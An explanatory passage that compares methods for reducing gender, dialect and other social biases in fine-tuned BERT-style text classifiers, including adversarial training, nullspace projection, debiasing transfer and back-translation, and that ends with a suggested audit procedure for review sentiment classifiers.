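| Model | Stereotyped, ordinary training | Stereotyped, RobustDebias | Meaningful, ordinary training | Meaningful, RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2% | 52.3% | 83.8% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 65.1% | 54.9% | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| DistilBERT | 59.2% | 53.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
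| ALBERT | 62.4% | 55.9% | 87.6% | 87.7% |

The reductions are large, with no loss of language ability. When the researchers added many sentences about age, body type and ability, so that gender, race and religion became minority topics, BERT's preference for stereotypes was higher with both methods (63.9% and 56.5%).

But the study doesn't show that worst-group training makes a sentiment classifier fairer, because Gandhi and colleagues didn't train one. Their groups were also based on kinds of bias, such as gender or religion, rather than on women and men as in the invented example. A model could have the same loss on sentences about gender as on sentences about religion and still treat women worse than men.

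The comparison with simpler worst-group training is hard to interpret too. The paper's formula for that method weights each group's average loss by the group's share of the batch and sums the results, which gives the ordinary average loss. The paper also describes its results as coming from a single training run in one place and as averages over five seeds in another.

Gandhi and colleagues note that earlier studies found worst-group methods to work poorly in very large models. This is likely because such a model can fit nearly every training example. The training loss is then near zero for every group, so it doesn't show which group to favour, even if the model does much worse on new texts from one group.

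### Removing the group from the features

Another approach is to delete information about the group from the features that the classification head receives. Ravfogel and colleagues developed a common version, iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to predict the group from the features, then subtracts the direction that the classifier used, much as SentDebias subtracts gender directions. It repeats these steps on the new features until a newly trained classifier does no better than chance.

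Han and colleagues compared this with other methods:

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 31.0 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Balancing within labels | 74.0% | 21.5 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Removing directions | 68.5% | 33.8 | 70.5% | 6.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74.3% | 22.2 | 81.1% | 12.7 |

Removing directions did not narrow the gap for tweets. For biographies, it narrowed the gap more than balancing did, but it also lowered accuracy by almost 12 points. Han and colleagues say that later work got better results from this method with more careful tuning, so the method may work better than the table suggests.

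A cue can survive because the procedure removes only the directions that a linear classifier learns to use. Suppose two features, each either 1 or −1, have the same sign in AAE tweets and opposite signs in standard English tweets, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither feature predicts the dialect on its own, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss gives both a weight of zero, and the procedure finds no direction to remove. But a head with an extra layer can compare the two signs and identify the dialect every time.

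Adversarial training doesn't have this limitation. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the group from the features, while the main network is trained to do its own task and make the adversary fail. When Elazar and Goldberg used this method on their sentiment classifier, the adversary's accuracy dropped to 49.0%, which is no better than chance.

They then trained a new network of the same design on the finished features. It predicted the dialect with 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets that the classifier hadn't seen in training. Without adversarial training, the figure had been 64.5%. The main network had apparently learned features that one particular adversary couldn't use to predict dialect, without removing all the dialect information. Sentiment accuracy also fell, from 67.4% to 64.7%. Using larger adversaries, or several at once, helped somewhat but didn't remove all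 the dialect information either.

A newer adversarial method may do better. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* that their method left minimal demographic information in the features on eight datasets. A developer would still have to measure the gap in the scores. In Han and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training and balancing reduced the gap for tweets by about the same amount, but adversarial training took about 45 times as long.

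Removing a direction may also remove meaning that the model needs. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) removed gender directions from Llama 3.1 8B and asked it to complete sentences about workers. The model used none of 20 target adjectives, such as "confident" and "caring", in 95% of its sentences. Three other models, which Mahesh only prompted, used none of them in 80% to 87% of their sentences. Without results for an unaltered Llama 3.1 8B, it is unclear how much of this the removal caused.

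Han and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, giving the classifier the author's group. With unbalanced tweets, this doubled the gap to 65.2 points. With balanced tweets, it reduced the gap to 13.8 points and raised accuracy to 74.9%, perhaps because the classifier could learn what the same words mean in each dialect. But using this version requires every author's group, and most review sites don't collect that information.

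### Starting from a model that someone else has debiased

All the methods so far require work from each developer, and several need demographic labels. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether one team could do this work in advance for other developers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing its bias, replaced the head, and then fine-tuned the model on another dataset without further bias mitigation.

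One method penalises a model for relying on words for groups, such as "Muslim". During training, it removes each such word from a text, measures how much the model's prediction changes, and adds the square of that change to the loss. The model can therefore lower its loss by ignoring these words.

They tried this with hate-speech data from two websites, Gab and Stormfront. The table shows the total difference between the false positive rate for each group's term and the overall rate, measured on template sentences. Lower is better. "Gab to Gab" means they used half of the Gab data for each stage.

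| Training | Gab to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Gab to Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Ordinary intermediate step first | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Debiased intermediate step first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Debiasing on the final dataset | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Some of the benefit lasted through the later fine-tuning, and task accuracy was no worse. But when the two datasets came from different sites, most of the improvement also appeared with an intermediate step without debiasing, so most of it seems to come from additional training on similar data. Debiasing on the final dataset worked much better in all three cases.

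Dialect was an exception. Jin and colleagues ran a detector of abusive posts on a collection of AAE tweets and treated all of them as harmless. A model fine-tuned only on the final dataset classified 78.8% of them correctly. Adding an earlier fine-tuning step with adversarial debiasing raised this to 81.2%, whereas adversarial debiasing on the final dataset lowered it to 77.5%. The improvement is small, but this is one of the few tests of whether a reduction in author bias survives further fine-tuning.

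The method failed in other cases. In a task about whom a pronoun refers to, gender bias was higher with the debiased intermediate step (9.3) than with no intermediate step (8.0). Trying to reduce several kinds of bias at once gave inconsistent results, and one combination produced a useless pronoun model in five of six runs.

Freezing the debiased layers to preserve the benefit usually made results worse. When the researchers froze them before training on Stormfront, the model's accuracy on harmless news sentences that mention a group fell from 81.2% to 64.6%. They suggest that a frozen model is less flexible and so more likely to rely on simple spurious cues.

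They tested only one later round of fine-tuning. A company that adapts the same model several times can't assume that the benefit will last.

### Translating reviews to flatten their style

A developer can also change the text the classifier receives instead of the classifier itself. Christiansen and colleagues machine-translated Danish Trustpilot reviews into English and back. Machine translation tends to replace unusual phrasing with more standard wording, which might hide a writer's age or gender. The translation reduced the number of different words in the reviews by 36% and brought each group's vocabulary closer to the average. This method requires no demographic labels.

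The researchers tested nine classifiers on the six age and gender groups. They used the F1 score to measure how well each classifier recognised negative reviews for each group, then subtracted the lowest group's score from the highest. The table shows three of the classifiers, which differ in how they represent and classify the text.

| Classifier | Original reviews | Translated when tested | Translated in training and testing |
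|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, nearest neighbour | 0.200 | 0.151 | 0.107 |
| BERT, support vector machine | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.150 |
| LASER, support vector machine | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.124 |

Translating only the test reviews narrowed the gap for eight of the nine classifiers. The exception recognised hardly any negative reviews even before translation. The paper's abstract says that translating only the test reviews reduced the gap by up to 47%, but the largest reduction in its detailed results is 27%. The 47% figure comes from the nearest-neighbour classifier after it was retrained on translated reviews. Retraining on translated reviews widened the gap for three of the five BERT classifiers.

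A smaller gap sometimes meant worse results for everyone. For the BERT support vector machine, translating the test reviews lowered the best group's score from 0.750 to 0.710 and the worst group's from 0.642 to 0.612. The LASER version was more promising because the worst group's score rose slightly, from 0.570 to 0.580.

Christiansen and colleagues measured how well the classifiers worked for each group, not whether they gave one group higher scores. Making the writing style more uniform should in principle reduce differences in scores too, but nobody has shown that it does. Translation also leaves mentions of the product in the text, so a classifier can still link beard trimmers with low ratings.

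### An audit for a review classifier

A team fine-tuning a review classifier could combine these methods and tests as follows. Some steps have stronger evidence than others, and no study has tested the whole procedure.

1. Record the product, the star rating and, where reviewers have stated it, the author's gender and age group. Count the labels for each group, first within each product and then overall. A gap that appears only in the overall count comes from the product mix. The arithmetic is certain, but whether a classifier turns such a mix into author bias remains untested.

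2. Train the same model design from random weights on the same reviews. If it shows a similar gap, the task data are enough to produce the bias, and a different base model may not help. This comparison was informative for biographies, toxic comments and photographs. It needs plenty of data, because a model without pre-training may be too inaccurate for its bias to mean much. If its gap is smaller, the difference could come from pre-training bias or simply from how well each model reads.

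3. Test subject bias by swapping gender words and names in real reviews, and compare the effect with that of harmless paraphrases. The evidence for using several wordings is good, since Seshadri and colleagues found that rewording a template often changed the result.

4. Test author bias separately, by comparing error rates on reviews by women and men with the same product category and rating. The tweet experiments found large dialect gaps that swapping "he" and "she" could not have revealed. This test needs many reviews. With 500 positive reviews from each group and true positive rates near 0.90, a gap of up to about four points could easily be due to chance.

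5. Repeat the training with at least five seeds and report the spread as well as the average. This step has strong support, because changing only the seed altered the measured bias considerably in several experiments. Five is a common choice in these studies, not a proven minimum.

6. Choose a remedy that fits the cue, then repeat both bias tests. For author bias, balancing the groups within each label is a sensible first choice because it is cheap and worked on tweets. If the gap comes from the product mix, the team should also balance the labels within each product, although this follows from the arithmetic and not from an experiment. For subject bias, gender-swapped copies are the obvious option, with weaker evidence. The team should measure accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each combination of group and label, since an ordinary test set can reward the classifier for using the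 cue.
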